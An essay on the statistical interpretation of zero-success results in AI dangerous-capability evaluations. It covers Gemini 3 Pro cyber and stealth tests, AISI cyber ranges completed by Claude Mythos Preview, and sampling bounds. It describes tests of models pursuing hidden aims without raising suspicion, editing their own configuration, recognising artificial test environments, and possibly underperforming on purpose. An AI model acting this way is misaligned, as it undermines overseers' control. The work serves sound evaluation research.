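### Thirteen unsolved attack challenges

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a more recent all-zero result. Google tests its models against *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older suite, enough to trigger an early warning. It solved none of 13 new challenges that each simulate a complete attack. The report cites this second result as confirming that the model was still below the critical level.

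The "0/13" counts challenges, not attempts. Google DeepMind considers a challenge solved if at least one of N attempts succeeds, so a challenge is unsolved only if all N attempts fail. According to the report, N ranges from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the challenge. An appendix lists N as 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't separately list the number of attempts at the 13 new challenges, whose results were preliminary.

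The table applies the four views at 75 and 10 attempts per challenge, with a 95% confidence level and a 5% tolerance. In the last row, each challenge has an independent 10% prior probability of being within reach, and a 5% success rate if it is.

| View | 75 attempts each | 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every bound (Bonferroni) | Each rate below 7.1% | Each rate below 42.7% |
| Claim about the whole suite | All rates below 3.9% | All rates below 25.9% |
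| Leave each bound uncorrected | Each rate below 3.9%, considered separately | Each rate below 25.9%, considered separately |
| Prior probabilities | 3% chance that at least one challenge is within reach | 57% chance that at least one is within reach |

With 75 attempts, whether the record meets the tolerance depends on the choice of view. The Bonferroni correction would require 109 attempts per challenge, while the claim about the whole suite requires only 59. Ten attempts are too few under any of the four views. The number of attempts therefore affects the bounds more than the choice of view does.

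The second view seems to fit best, since Google DeepMind used the 13 failures together to support one conclusion. But the all-or-nothing rule requires the evaluator to decide beforehand that any success would block the claim. Google DeepMind has cybersecurity experts judge from the results whether the model has reached the critical level, and the report does not say that one solved challenge would have changed their conclusion. If the experts might have accepted one success and still relied on the other 12 failures, those 12 bounds would need a correction.

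Moving from the older suite to the newer one is not in itself a statistical error. The bounds for the new challenges rest on new attempts, and Google says it built the newer suite because it expected the old one to become too easy. It remains unclear whether a model must complete an entire attack before it provides dangerous help. A model that solves 11 of 12 individual bottleneck tasks might already save a human attacker a lot of work.

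Treating the 13 challenges as 13 failed attempts would give a 95% upper bound of 20.6%. This could bound the share of similar challenges that the model would solve at least once only if the 13 were a random sample of those challenges, but Google designed the suite to cover seven types of attack. The 20.6% also isn't a bound on the success rate for any particular challenge.

A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% success rate would solve a challenge 10% of the time with ten attempts, 53% with 75 and 87% with 200. Readers therefore can't tell from "11/12 solved" whether the model usually succeeds or succeeded only once on each solved challenge. They would need the number of successes on each challenge to use a method that permits a few successes or pools the counts.

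### Stealth and situational awareness

The same report also tested abilities that a model might need to undermine human control. In the *stealth* challenges, the model has to pursue a hidden aim without raising suspicion, and in the *situational awareness* challenges, it has to work out and use facts about its own set-up. For example, one situational awareness challenge limits the length of the model's outputs, and the model can finish only by noticing the limit and editing its own configuration file.

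An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google considered similar to the final one, solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges, with 50 attempts at each. Google DeepMind states that a cybersecurity challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, but it plots normalised scores for these 15 challenges, so an unsolved one may not mean 50 complete failures.

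Suppose the evaluator has a mixed record, with no successes on 11 of 15 challenges. Fifty attempts per challenge are too few to show that the success rate on any of the 11 is below a tolerance of 5%, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. At a tolerance of 10%, the methods give different results.

| Method | Attempts needed per challenge | Are 50 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29 | Yes |
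| Benjamini and Hochberg | 32 | Yes |
| Hochberg | 44 | Yes |
| Bonferroni | 55 | No |
| All-or-nothing | Never clears them | No |

If the results are independent, Hochberg's method seems the most useful here because it would clear all 11 while limiting the chance of any false clearance to 5%.

Google argues that a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm in the ways the company considers most important. Showing that the model lacks either would therefore be enough, which gives the developer two chances to reach a reassuring conclusion. If the developer plans to rely on whichever suite gives the more reassuring result, it should divide the error allowance between the two.

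The number of stealth evaluations is also slightly unclear. Google DeepMind mentions five in one passage and four in another, and reports results for four. A missing fifth evaluation would barely change the Bonferroni bounds, but readers would want to know whether the model had succeeded at it.

The report describes some checks for false failures. Google sampled transcripts and looked for 12 kinds of problem, including tool errors and messages from a faulty test environment. It also looked for deliberate underperformance and found none, though it found several cases where the model recognised that its environment was artificial.

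### Cyber ranges that models later completed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with many steps between the first foothold and the final goal. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

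Claude Opus 4.6 had also made ten attempts with the same budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and finished none of them. Those ten failures only lower the upper bound on its success rate to 25.9%. If the two models had the same success rate, there would be a 10.5% chance that all three successes in the 20 attempts came from Mythos Preview, so the completions alone are weak evidence that the newer model is better. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative than Opus 4.6's lack of completions.

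The evidence on some older models was even weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million. All of them failed, so the upper bound on its success rate is 18.1% for the smaller budget and 45.1% for the larger one. The evaluator can't use all 15 attempts to bound the rate at 100 million tokens, because the two budgets are different set-ups. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and these failures don't bound the success rate there.

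Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The report doesn't give the number of attempts, but it explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the industrial part. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. The milestone method would start the agent at the industrial part, which could test that ability separately.

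By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. Neither range still had an all-zero record. AISI notes that capability can jump noticeably between versions of the same model, without a new release.

The difference between checkpoints matters more than a correction for having two ranges. With ten failures on each range, the Bonferroni correction would raise the 95% upper bound from 25.9% to 30.8%. But even a much tighter bound for the April checkpoint would not have applied to the checkpoint AISI tested in May.

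Smaller changes to the set-up can also matter. On the six longest tasks in a separate suite, which take experts at least eight hours each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. A safety case would need failures recorded without the limit.

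### Where all-zero records still occur

The bounds for zero successes suit agent tasks with a clear finish, such as capturing a hidden file or taking over a network. They suit other dangerous capabilities less well, because several of the evaluations in Google DeepMind's report don't give a simple count of failed attempts. The evidence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came mainly from multiple-choice questions, open-ended answers and expert red-teaming. Research engineering tasks produced continuous scores, and manipulation was measured by comparing groups of people.

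In cybersecurity, all-zero records have mostly come from new suites that evaluators built because models were solving the old ones. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. AISI's ranges lacked active defenders and real-time incident response, and AISI planned to add both. The harder ranges may produce new all-zero records, at least for a while.

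Even when an evaluation's zero successes are genuine, an attacker may be able to afford enough attempts to succeed. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by the AI evaluation company Irregular, points out that evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred attempts, while an attacker may be able to pay for thousands. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the first success costs $100 on average.

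After n failures and no successes, the rule of three puts the average number of attempts needed for a success above about n/3. An evaluator can therefore rule out an average cost per success only if it is below about a third of what the evaluation spent on the task. With 75 failures at $1 each, that is about $25. Ruling out an average cost below $10,000 would take nearly 30,000 failures at the same price. For simultaneous claims about 13 tasks, the Bonferroni correction lowers the fraction from about a third to 18%.

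Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about tests for harmful outputs. In an audit of eight evaluation suites, the benchmarks were large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An evaluator needs 138 results with no harmful output to double the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. By the same formula, 75 failed attempts at a task would raise the odds of the lower success rate by a factor of only 1.46.

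### Official guidance

In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and intends them for voluntary use. The announcement does not mention correcting for the number of tasks. The next month, NIST's *New Report* introduced a separate publication on statistical models for benchmarks. It warns that common reporting methods may rely on unstated assumptions or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. This warning also applies to an all-zero table that omits the number of attempts.

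An international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) goes no further on this question because it excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes evaluations of AI agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to other guidance, including the NIST draft, for the additional problems that agents raise.
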